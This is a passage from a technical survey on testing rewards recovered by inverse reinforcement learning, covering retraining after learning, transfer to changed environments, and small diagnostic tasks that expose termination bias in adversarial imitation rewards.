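Suppose the final network gives 0.2 for each step spent waiting in cell 1 and the correct reward everywhere else. The in-loop policy still goes right and scores 9.90. A new policy starts by moving at random and soon finds cell 1. Going there from cell 3 and waiting forever returns 0.99² × 20 = 19.60, so the best policy for the frozen reward moves away from the goal and earns no true reward. With the earlier example's bonus of 0.1, going to cell 1 and waiting there returns 9.80, so going right is still best, though a policy trained with too little exploration could end up waiting in cell 1.

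Millard and Baheri (2026), in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on this kind of loss for finite worlds. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the recovered one, π* and π̂ their optimal policies, and J the return under R. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · max |R − R̂|

where the maximum runs over all state-action pairs. With the bonus of 0.2 the limit is 40, about four times the actual loss. The proof uses only the errors at pairs that one of the two policies visits. But the new policy goes wherever R̂ is high, and nobody knows beforehand where that is, so the bound has to cover every pair. A perfect fit on the demonstrated states therefore guarantees nothing.

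Methods that solve the planning problem completely for every candidate reward have some protection against failing a retraining test, because they have in effect already run one on each candidate. Adversarial methods give up this protection to save computation. In the experiments of Sapora and colleagues, the policy trains on one batch of 20,480 simulator steps between changes to the reward. Over 2,441 batches, that comes to 50 million steps, the same number used to train the expert. Training a policy for 50 million steps on each of the 2,441 rewards would take about 122 billion steps.

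### EvIL: failures after retraining, and four remedies

Sapora and colleagues built their IRL baseline on GAIL, with later improvements such as a penalty that keeps the classifier from changing too sharply. The classifier's input was states only, without actions. For each simulated robot, they supplied 100 trajectories from a trained expert. Most papers use one to ten, so a shortage of demonstrations probably doesn't explain their results. They ran five seeds.

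New policies trained on the final reward did badly on all four robots. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid they stopped improving at a level below the expert's. In Ant their return was negative, which is worse than the robot would normally earn by standing still. Sapora and colleagues suspect that some of these policies were stuck in local optima and would not have recovered with more training.

Three of their remedies change how the reward is learned.

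- **A buffer of past policies.** An ordinary adversarial method trains the classifier on the expert and the latest policy. If the ant fell over in round 100 and no longer falls in round 2,000, nothing in the current data reminds the classifier that falling is bad. Sapora and colleagues keep the trajectories of all past policies and train the classifier against the whole collection.
- **Ensembles.** Five classifiers each train on data from their own policy, and the reward is the average of their outputs. An isolated high value from one classifier then counts for only a fifth as much. The five policies also visit different states, which widens the region where the reward has some basis in data.
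- **Random resets.** From time to time the method replaces the learner with an untrained policy, with a probability that falls steadily during the run. The classifier therefore keeps seeing the clumsy behaviour that a new policy will start with.

With all three, plus some extra regularisation, retrained policies did much better given enough training, though learning was still slow in Walker and Ant. Sapora and colleagues also removed or added the parts one at a time and measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards on the states the learner visited:

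| Version | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Plain IRL with a larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Plain IRL with the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Plain IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All remedies | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All remedies except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All remedies except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Resets account for most of the improvement. With five agents, adding them to plain IRL brings the correlation to 0.63, close to the full method's 0.67, and removing them from the full method loses most of the gain. A larger network gives a worse result, so the plain reward did not fail for lack of capacity. Shaping can distort these raw correlations, and resets also change which states the learner visits and therefore which states are used to calculate them. The ordering still fits the explanation that the plain method's data lacked bad behaviour.

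The fourth remedy addresses speed. Once the reward is fixed, an evolutionary search looks for a potential Φ that makes the reward easier to learn from. In each generation the search adds random noise εᵢ to the potential's parameters θ to make 64 variants, trains a new policy on each shaped reward, and records the area under its learning curve, AUCᵢ. It then moves the parameters towards the variants that learned fastest:

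θ ← θ + α/(Nσ) · Σ AUCᵢ εᵢ

Here N is 64, σ sets the size of the noise and α is a learning rate. The learning curve plots the recovered reward because the method has no access to the true reward. Over 300 generations, the method takes 19,200 training runs, and most of them cover only the early part of training.

Adding the evolved shaping term improved retraining on every robot. Hopper and Humanoid matched or exceeded the expert, and Ant scored thousands of points more than it did with the plain IRL reward. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the improvement must come from easier learning. The plain reward therefore looked bad partly because the algorithm could not learn from it in the time available.

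In theory, the expert's value function is an ideal potential. Sapora and colleagues tried the value estimates left over from training the expert, which helped in Ant but slowed learning in the other three tasks. They suggest that such estimates are accurate only on states a skilled policy visits. If so, the estimates have the same weakness as the recovered reward.

### More in-loop training can make the reward worse

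McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences instead of demonstrations. Their method collects short segments of behaviour from the current policy, obtains a judgement on which of two segments is better, and fits a reward to the judgements. The policy then trains on the new reward and supplies further segments. To keep a known true reward, they generated the judgements artificially, with the probability of preferring segment A to segment B set to

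P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) is the true reward summed over segment A.

In HalfCheetah they fixed the number of comparisons at 2,000, spread over 50 rounds, and varied only how long the policy trained between rounds. Training ranged from 20,000 to 160,000 simulator steps per round, or from one million to eight million in total. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

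Longer training raised the in-loop policy's true return but lowered that of the retrained policies, so choosing the training budget by in-loop score would have selected the setting with the worst recovered rewards. Each setting had 50 retrainings but only ten independent rewards, with five retrainings per reward, so the evidence is weaker than 50 independent runs would provide. Still, the two measures ranked the settings in opposite orders, which is more serious than a general drop in scores.

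McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the segments. With eight million steps, the policy soon became competent, so nearly all the segments showed fast running. With one million, the segments were spread much more evenly from poor to good. Comparing two segments of fast running doesn't show whether crawling is better than lying still, which is what a new policy has to learn first. This explanation is a hypothesis, because they did not rebalance the segments while holding the training budget fixed.

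A second experiment isolates a different cause. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides a 20 × 20 grid into an inside and an outside half, and the true reward favours staying inside. The in-loop policy mostly stays inside, so the reward network gets little data about the outside half. In some runs, the network assigned an outside cell a higher value than any inside cell. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions".

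They ran 20 seeds. With a single reward network, some retrained policies did substantially better than the in-loop policy, and almost as many did substantially worse, with true returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as its in-loop counterpart. The ensemble hardly changed the in-loop scores, so in-loop evaluation alone would not have shown its benefit.

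Averaging works here because the errors in unvisited cells differ from network to network. If these errors were independent, averaging five networks would reduce the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's. The values in visited cells change little because they are based on data, so a falsely high value in an unvisited cell is less likely to exceed them.

In a 10 × 10 room with a reward in one corner, however, longer training did not harm the retrained policies, which did slightly better than the in-loop ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment the in-loop policy either finds the best behaviour for each reward or fails altogether, which leaves little room for gradual decline. They also caution that their true rewards are simple and that the failures in Atari may have other causes.

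Preferences carry information that demonstrations lack, so these results apply to IRL only by analogy. The analogy is close in the relevant respect, though, because as an adversarial learner improves, its data and the expert's come to cover the same narrow set of states, and neither includes the mistakes an untrained policy makes.

### Rewards that do train new policies

Retraining sometimes succeeds. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) retrained policies on rewards learned from a single expert trajectory, and McKinney and colleagues describe the results as matching expert performance. The method measures the gap between the states the agent visits and those the expert visits, using any of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ni and colleagues derive the gradient of that gap with respect to the reward parameters, then reduce the gap by gradient descent.

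They describe the result as a stationary reward, a fixed function that should produce the expert's behaviour on its own, whereas a classifier's output only has to improve the current policy slightly.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the claim by Sapora and colleagues that modern deep IRL rewards do not permit effective retraining. The rewards that failed in their experiments came from a GAIL-style method. Ni and colleagues also found that adversarial rewards can fail. When they retrained on AIRL's reward in HalfCheetah, the new policy earned −0.03 times the expert's return. *f-IRL* adds a case where another kind of reward succeeded. The evidence supports a claim about certain training procedures but is too narrow to support one about deep IRL in general.

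Under the instructions for Ni and colleagues' published *f-IRL* code, the user chooses one of several saved reward models before training a policy from scratch. If someone chooses by comparing true returns, the *f-IRL* score is for the best reward of the run, which a user without the true reward could not identify. The method may also be sensitive to its settings, since its in-loop policies failed on Walker2d and HalfCheetah in the PIRO experiments.

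LFIRL, the method of Chen and colleagues, offers a further test because it trains no policy while it learns the reward, so any reported return must come from a policy trained afterwards. Chen and colleagues tried two versions on three simulated robots. The versions differ in the reference policy, which represents behaviour without a goal. One reference policy picks actions uniformly at random, and the other is an untrained network that gives each state its own distribution over actions.

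| Task | Uniform reference | Network reference | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 285 (90%) | 208 (66%) | 316 |
| Walker2d | 4,933 (84%) | 4,722 (81%) | 5,861 |
| Hopper | 3,414 (83%) | 3,868 (94%) | 4,098 |

These rewards train competent policies, although none quite matches the expert. One likely reason they work is that LFIRL fits its reward to transitions from the reference policy as well as from the expert. A new policy starts out acting more or less at random, so it begins in states covered by the reward network's training data. The reward values there are still partly extrapolated, because the method learns its Q-function from expert actions and small perturbations of them.

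### Do retraining and other measures agree?

Chen and colleagues evaluated recovered rewards in three ways. They trained a new policy on the reward in three point mazes and a simulated kitchen, then counted successes or completed subtasks. For the Adroit pen and Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, they collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and measured how often the reward distinguished the two. They also correlated the recovered reward with the true one on all six tasks.

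The mazes allow a comparison between retraining and correlation:

| Maze | Success after retraining | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Medium | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Largest | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The reward for the largest maze has the highest Pearson correlation but the lowest success rate. On a longer route, a new policy has more chances to go wrong, and each error in the reward has more chances to affect it, so a correlation of 0.84 may be enough in a small maze but not in a large one. The larger maze is also harder to learn under any reward, which could also explain the low success rate. Separating these explanations would require the success rates of policies trained on the true reward in the same mazes.

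Even the Pearson and Spearman correlations rank the methods differently. In the smallest maze, AIRL's reward ranks seventh of nine by Pearson and second by Spearman, while ML-IRL's ranks second by Pearson and sixth by Spearman.

The measures do agree at a coarser level. LFIRL has the highest Pearson correlation on five of the six tasks, and Chen and colleagues report that it is best or nearly best in most of the retraining comparisons. But those comparisons plot the other methods as training curves and LFIRL as a single final score, so it is unclear whether the other methods' frozen rewards went through the same test. No task had both retraining and trajectory classification, so the two can't be compared directly. Classification is probably easier to pass, because a reward can rank every good trajectory in the sample above every bad one and still have a false peak where neither set goes.

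A better check of agreement would use many rewards for the same task. Chen and colleagues could have done this, because they varied LFIRL's settings and retrained each time. One setting is the margin by which expert actions must outscore nearby ones, and halving it cut success in the smallest maze from 0.98 to 0.57. Correlations for those variants would have shown whether correlation, which takes less compute than retraining, detects such a drop.

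McKinney and colleagues compared EPIC distance with the performance of retrained policies, and the two measures disagreed. In the 10 × 10 room, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 steps of in-loop training, while the retrained policies did as well as before. The learned reward was getting worse in ways that didn't affect the best behaviour in that room. Those errors might matter in another environment, so the distance was not necessarily wrong.

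### Objections to retraining as a test

Retraining tests the learning algorithm as well as the reward. A low score can mean that the reward is wrong, that it is right but hard to learn from, or that the algorithm was poorly tuned. EvIL's evolved shaping shows that a correct reward can be hard to learn from.

In small worlds, an experimenter can compute the new policies directly instead of training them, as McKinney and colleagues did. This rules out the training algorithm as a cause of failure, so the failures in the divided room came from the reward. In larger worlds, a policy trained on the true reward gives a reference for comparison, but not an upper limit. Sapora and colleagues found that evolved shaping sped up learning even on the robots' hand-written rewards, so a recovered reward could be easier to learn from than the true one. Running a second algorithm or training for longer also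 helps to show whether the reward or the training is at fault. The objection matters much less to someone who plans to reuse the reward, because they will have to train a policy on it too and need to know whether this works.

A more practical difficulty is that retraining takes extra compute. If retraining takes as long as the IRL run did, one retraining per seed doubles the number of simulator steps, and McKinney and colleagues needed 50 extra runs for every setting in their HalfCheetah experiment. Doubling the steps is feasible for most simulated robots, and researchers can limit the test to their final rewards. They can also screen out bad candidates first with reward distances or correlations, provided that they base the final decision on retraining.

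The evolved shaping takes much more resources, and Sapora and colleagues say that running it in the real world would probably use more than it saved. They recommend it where a simulator that is easy to run can replace real practice that is hard to obtain. Running times also need careful comparison when methods produce different things. In the smallest maze, LFIRL takes 0.43 hours and AIRL, the fastest alternative, takes 1.38, but AIRL's time includes producing a policy, which a user of LFIRL still has to train.

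McKinney and colleagues accept that retraining is unnecessary where a policy need only work passably in its training environment, since the user can keep the in-loop policy and discard the reward. But they argue that a method that has passed only a test of the in-loop policy has learned a policy, with the reward serving as a training aid, and that its developers should not say it has learned a reward. The distinction matters if the user later wants a stronger learning algorithm or a different network, because either requires training a new policy on the old reward.

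## Tests in changed environments: imitation against reward recovery

A reward that passes a retraining test in its original environment may still fail in a different one. In a transfer test, the experimenter changes the environment, trains a new policy there on the recovered reward, and scores that policy by the true reward. Such tests are relevant to an old dispute about whether to judge an IRL method by how well its policy imitates the expert or by whether it has found the expert's reward. The two criteria give similar results when the environment stays the same.

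### Why a fixed environment asks for less than the true reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that exact reward recovery is unnecessary for comparing policies when the transition rule and the discount factor do not change. The proof uses the maximum-entropy model of a noisy expert. It starts from a relaxed problem, which asks only for a reward that explains the behaviour. One solution, mentioned earlier, is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, u(s, a) = log π(a | s). The others all have the form

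r(s, a) = u(s, a) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)]

for some function c of the state, which is potential shaping. Because shaping moves the value of every policy in a state by the same amount, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every solution, including the true reward.

For the driver from the first section, the motorway returns −19 and the river road −23, so a driver who follows the noisy model with β = 1 turns right for the motorway on 98.2% of mornings. The log-probabilities are −0.018 for turning right and −4.018 for turning left. Suppose every other junction has only one road out, so that taking it has a log-probability of 0. Adding the log-probabilities along each route then puts the motorway ahead by 4, the same margin as under the true reward.

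If roadworks send the right turn to the detour junction, from which the drive to the office returns −30, the true return from turning right is −10 − 27 = −37. The river road is then better by 14, but the log-probabilities still favour the right turn by 4. Changing the discount factor can also make their ranking of the routes wrong. At γ = 0.4, the true returns are −14 by the motorway and −13 by the river, but the log-probabilities still favour the motorway.

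Exact recovery therefore matters when the dynamics or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward values themselves. It requires information that behaviour in one environment does not contain. In GenPQR, the 2025 paper's method, the user supplies this information by fixing the average reward in each state, for example by declaring that doing nothing always earns 0. A wrong declaration would give a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly but fails after a change. AIRL instead assumes that the reward depends only on the state, and other methods use demonstrations from several environments.

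The theorem also assumes that the action probabilities are known in every state. That assumption did not hold for the rewards that failed retraining in the previous section, because the learner had little or no data on the states that a new policy visits first.

### AIRL's maze and ant

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL's assumption in random worlds with 16 states and four actions, where acting in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped reward when it depended on both state and action. When they then drew new transition probabilities, the state-only reward still produced optimal behaviour, while the state-action reward produced behaviour only slightly better than random.

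Fu and colleagues' two larger tests have since become standard. In the maze test, a point learns to reach a goal by going round the left side of a wall, then must go round the right side. In the other, a four-legged ant learns to run, then must move with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. In the changed environments, Fu and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's rewards but reused GAIL's learned policies without further training.

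On the disabled ant, state-only AIRL scored an average of 130.3 over five runs, compared with −58.8 for GAIL's policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The AIRL ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. In the maze, no method except state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. New policies trained on the state-action rewards went back along the old path, which the wall now blocked.

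*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later repeated the tests. The table combines their scores with the original ones. Higher scores are better.

| Test | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered maze | −8.07 (2018), −8.87 (2022) | −19.28 (2018) | −29.9 (original) |
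| Disabled ant | 130.3 (original), 175.5 (2018), 111.7 (2022) | 46.1 (2018) | −58.8 (original) |

Comparing the two kinds of AIRL reward is more informative than comparing either with GAIL, because both AIRL rewards are used to train a new policy in the changed environment. GAIL's policy is not retrained there, so its low score combines the effects of having no usable reward and no further training. GAIL's failure is also not inevitable, since a version with a learned weight for each state beat AIRL in the maze in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

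AIRL does not always succeed either. In the EPIC experiments described earlier, policies trained on its state-only reward did badly in a similar altered maze. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) replaced AIRL's learning algorithm with one that reuses old data, and retraining the disabled ant on the resulting reward failed. The paper suggests that the leg sizes in the original test may have made relearning easier.

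Fu and colleagues also ran ordinary imitation tests, which they liken to "testing on the training set". With 50 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, AIRL's state-action version scored 1,839.8, slightly more than the expert's 1,811.2, while the state-only version scored 891.9. Someone choosing by imitation score would pick the state-action version, even though it transfers badly. Part of the gap may arise because a state-only reward cannot directly express HalfCheetah's control cost. If so, AIRL's assumption that the reward depends only on state can lower imitation performance when the true reward also depends on actions.

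### The learning algorithm inside AIRL

Changing how AIRL trains its policy can produce a similar reversal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's data, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and adds a bonus for random behaviour. On four simulated robots, AIRL learned faster with SAC and came close to the expert, well ahead of AIRL with PPO, but the rewards it recovered with SAC transferred poorly.

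Zhang and colleagues ran five transfer tests with five seeds each: three pairs of mazes, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. In every test, the best combination was to recover the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC. It nearly matched SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards saved at several random points late in training all worked, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice of reward. These transfer results are strong evidence against the claim, made in their discussion of imitation, that a good policy guarantees a good reward.

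Their explanation for the failure is less convincing than the result. They derive that AIRL with SAC recovers

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a′ | s′)]

where f is a function of the state and α sets the size of the randomness bonus. The last term depends on the policy, and so on the old dynamics. But the derivation assumes an expert that ignores the bonus and a learner that receives it. Fu and colleagues' proof gives the bonus to both, and the extra term does not arise.

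A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), uses the same five tests but offers a different explanation, the variance that comes from correcting old data with importance weights. However, standard SAC does not use those weights. PPO does seem to give more transferable rewards in these tests, but the cause remains unclear.

Both papers also propose a new condition for when AIRL's reward transfers. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and I the identity matrix. The condition is

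rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Fu and colleagues had instead required a chain of links between every two states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state. The first of the two papers gives an example with random transitions that meets this requirement but fails the rank condition. The follow-up proves that very large random matrices almost always satisfy the rank condition.

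The rank condition is not sufficient. Suppose three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. P − I then has rank 2, as required, but the agent's choices have no effect. Its behaviour therefore fits every state-only reward equally well, and the recovered reward may be wrong in an environment where choices matter. Fu and colleagues' condition correctly excludes this case, because each state has only one successor and so no two states are linked. The proof in the 2024 papers averages over actions, which discards the constraint that would have excluded it.

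### New goals instead of new dynamics

A test can also put the agent in unfamiliar states while keeping the dynamics the same. Success then depends on whether the reward has sensible values in states that no expert visited. The shaping ambiguity that causes problems for AIRL in the maze is harmless here because the dynamics have not changed.

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods put high reward along the demonstrated paths and low reward everywhere else. Their method updates the policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions then differ from the expert's, and differentiates through the policy update to adjust the reward and shrink that difference. The reward has to guide a learner that is still exploring, so training covers states off the expert's path.

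In the main test, a simulated arm with seven joints has 20 steps to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The 100 demonstrations have goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides. New policies trained for those same goals succeeded in 100% of episodes with the reward recovered by BC-IRL and 96% with the one recovered by AIRL. Szot and colleagues then drew goals from larger cubes and either trained a new policy on the frozen reward or reused the old policy unchanged. The table gives success rates, averaged over three seeds.

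| Side of goal cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | AIRL policy | GAIL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 40 cm | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 55 cm | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

At 40 cm, retraining on either AIRL's or BC-IRL's reward works far better than reusing a policy. At 55 cm, where the original cube fills only about 5% of the volume, retraining on AIRL's reward works no better than reusing its old policy or a cloned one. A recovered reward therefore helps only as far as it extrapolates. BC-IRL's reward extrapolates further, though its success rate at 55 cm has a spread of 0.16 over the three seeds.

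Results on a simpler task suggest why AIRL falls behind. The reward is learned from four demonstrations, and a point must then reach the centre of a plane from new starting positions. After five million training steps, policies trained on AIRL's reward finished at an average distance of 0.53 from the goal, against 0.04 for BC-IRL. After 15 million steps, AIRL's distance fell to 0.08. Its reward peaked in nearly the right place but gave little guidance towards that peak, so the large distance at five million steps was due more to slow learning than to a wrong goal.

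Guided cost learning, an older maximum-entropy method, did worst in the same experiment. Its in-loop policy finished at distance 0.00, the best of all, but a new policy trained on its reward finished at 2.07 even from the original starting positions.

### Demonstrations from several environments

Demonstrations from a second environment may resolve ambiguity about a reward. Each environment has its own set of shaping changes to the reward that cannot be detected from behaviour there. If two experts share a reward but act in different environments, the only changes that remain undetermined are those undetectable in both. Earlier work gave a rank condition under which these are only constant shifts. When that condition holds and the experts' policies are known exactly, the recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer to any dynamics.

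In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that the guarantee fails when the policies have to be estimated from demonstrations. Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other expert's environment, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

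Suppose IRL recovers the true reward with its sign reversed. In the first environment, the expert's actions make no difference, so the expert is also optimal under the reversed reward. In the second, they make almost no difference, so the expert is nearly optimal under it, and a finite set of demonstrations may not expose the error even though the rank condition holds for every β above zero. Under the model's assumptions, in a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, it stays about two-thirds of the time with the true reward but only about one-third with the reversed reward.

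Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. The shaping changes hidden in each environment form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a plane, and principal angles measure how far two subspaces point apart. The smallest angle is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants. The next one, θ₂, controls transfer. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, the true loss in any new environment is at most

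ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

where η and σ depend on the decision problem and on how the model rewards randomness. For small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the bound. In the counterexample the angle shrinks with β, so the bound becomes useless even though the rank condition still holds.

They also prove that a reward recovered from a single expert transfers approximately when the largest principal angle between the original and new environments is small. This fits the common experience that mild changes to the environment do little harm.

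The bounds are very weak as numerical guarantees. With the usual entropy bonus, the constant in the two-expert bound includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ), which is about 17 million for four actions and γ = 0.9. The theorem is more useful for predicting which environments will help. In a windy grid world, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from one expert in a north wind and one in an east wind, then tested it in a south wind and in still air with the actions relabelled. Stronger winds made the experts' environments differ more, and transfer improved as the angle grew.

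### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. This suits a laboratory that can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where good behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

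They prove that after the first phase, the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for any parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues trained each method on 100 demonstrations in small random worlds, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. The ten training environments were either uniformly diverse, so that rewards transferred poorly between every pair, or arbitrarily diverse, so that some pairs were close and others far apart. The table gives average losses multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

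| Method | Environments used | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | Chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | Chosen | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, cycling throughout | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

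With one training environment, IRL did worse than cloning in both columns, even though IRL used a new policy for each new environment and cloning used the same policy throughout. With the uniformly diverse set, a single imitation policy trained across several environments beat single-environment IRL by a wide margin. The variety of the demonstrations mattered more there than whether the method learned a reward. Reward learning did better than imitation when it also had several training environments.

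The benefit of choosing environments was small when all of them were about equally informative and large when they were not. Among 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. Active choice often selected mazes with no route to any goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that the reward is the same in every square it can reach. When Villin and colleagues used environments that all revealed the same information, every method, including imitation, performed similarly.

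The version without the cycling phase did best on unseen environments, but the guarantee covers only the version with that phase. The experiments also use small worlds and assume that the expert fits the noisy model exactly, with a known level of randomness.

### The case for each criterion

Imitation is the right criterion when the policy will run in the environment where the expert worked, and it would be a mistake to reject GAIL there because its reward is uninformative. Comparing behaviour also avoids the need for a theory of why the expert sometimes errs, which recovering a reward requires. A recovered reward is not necessarily the safer choice after the environment changes, as AIRL's results with distant goals and the results of single-environment IRL showed.

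The argument for evaluating the reward itself is that a method can score equally well on imitation whether it recovers the true reward or only the log-probabilities of the expert's actions. But the two lead to different forecasts of how drivers will respond to a closed road, or households to a new tax. Anyone who makes such a forecast, or reports what an expert cares about, therefore needs evidence beyond imitation scores. The method's developers should provide it, because claiming to have recovered a reward implies that it can predict behavior when conditions change.

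Ranking policies in an unchanged environment falls between the two. A hospital that wants to compare treatment rules for its own patients needs more than a copy of its physicians, but by the 2025 theorem the logarithms of their choice probabilities would be enough, provided the physicians choose as the model assumes. If they avoid a drug out of habit, the hospital would mistake the drug's low log-probability for a low value, and a perfect imitation score would not reveal the error.

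Transfer tests are limited to the changes someone thought to try. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's angles could be used to measure how demanding a test is, but computing them requires the transition probabilities, which are rarely available for a simulated robot. In practice, evaluators can instead try several dissimilar changes, as Zhang and colleagues did in their maze and ant experiments.

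## Small tasks built to expose one fault at a time

When a method fails on a simulated ant, the cause may be the recovered reward, the learning algorithm, a bug or the rule for ending an episode, and the score does not show which. A diagnostic task is a simulated world so simple that one particular fault changes the score and little else can. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compares such tasks to unit tests of single parts of a program. Diagnostic tasks are less realistic than a full test, but they are fast and reliable and can locate a failure. The fault they show most clearly, termination bias, also distorts scores on the larger suites.

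### Termination bias in three states

There are two common ways to turn D, the output of GAIL's classifier, into a reward:

positive form: r = −log(1 − D)

negative form: r = log D

Both rewards rise with D, so both favour steps that resemble the expert's. But the first is never negative and the second is never positive. Most implementations stop adding rewards when an episode ends, which has the same effect as giving a reward of zero at every later step. The positive form therefore favours long episodes, and the negative form favours short ones.

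Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show the problem in a world with states 1, 2 and a goal. From 1 the agent moves to 2. From 2 it can go back to 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal, while the learner goes back once before finishing. The best possible classifier compares how often each of them takes each step:

| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of learner's steps | D | Positive reward |
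|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are:

straight to the goal: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

one detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

never finishing: 0.693 / (1 − 0.99²) = 34.8

(Kostrikov and colleagues print rewards of 0.3 and 0.477, the same values in base-10 logarithms.) The classifier is correct and gives no reward for the wasted step, yet the agent gains by taking it. If the agent loops more, the classifier will raise the reward for finishing. But to beat endless looping, that reward must exceed 34.5, which requires 1 − D to fall below about 10⁻¹⁵. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, point out that implementations cap the reward to keep training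 stable. They also show the problem is general. If every expert action earns the same positive reward and every other action earns zero, stopping one step short of the goal and looping there beats finishing whenever the discount factor is above 0.618.

The negative form causes the opposite problem, because an agent can stop the penalties by ending the episode. In a task where the expert stays upright, the agent can do this by falling over. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early rewards are mostly negative because an untrained policy is easy to tell from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

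### High scores from a constant reward

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much the reward's sign alone contributes by fixing the discriminator's output D at 0.5 for every step, which makes the positive reward a constant 0.693. With no demonstrations, the agent reached a return of about 1,000 on Hopper, a third of the expert's return and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Hopper's bonus for staying upright adds up to roughly the same amount over a full episode.

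Jena and colleagues tested positive and negative constant rewards on five grid tasks. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it must first fetch a key and open a door. The other three tasks can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors, and the episode ends at any of them, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, though the agent should open the red one first. DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives success rates over three seeds, with 20 episodes each.

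| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, learned | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, constant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative, learned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
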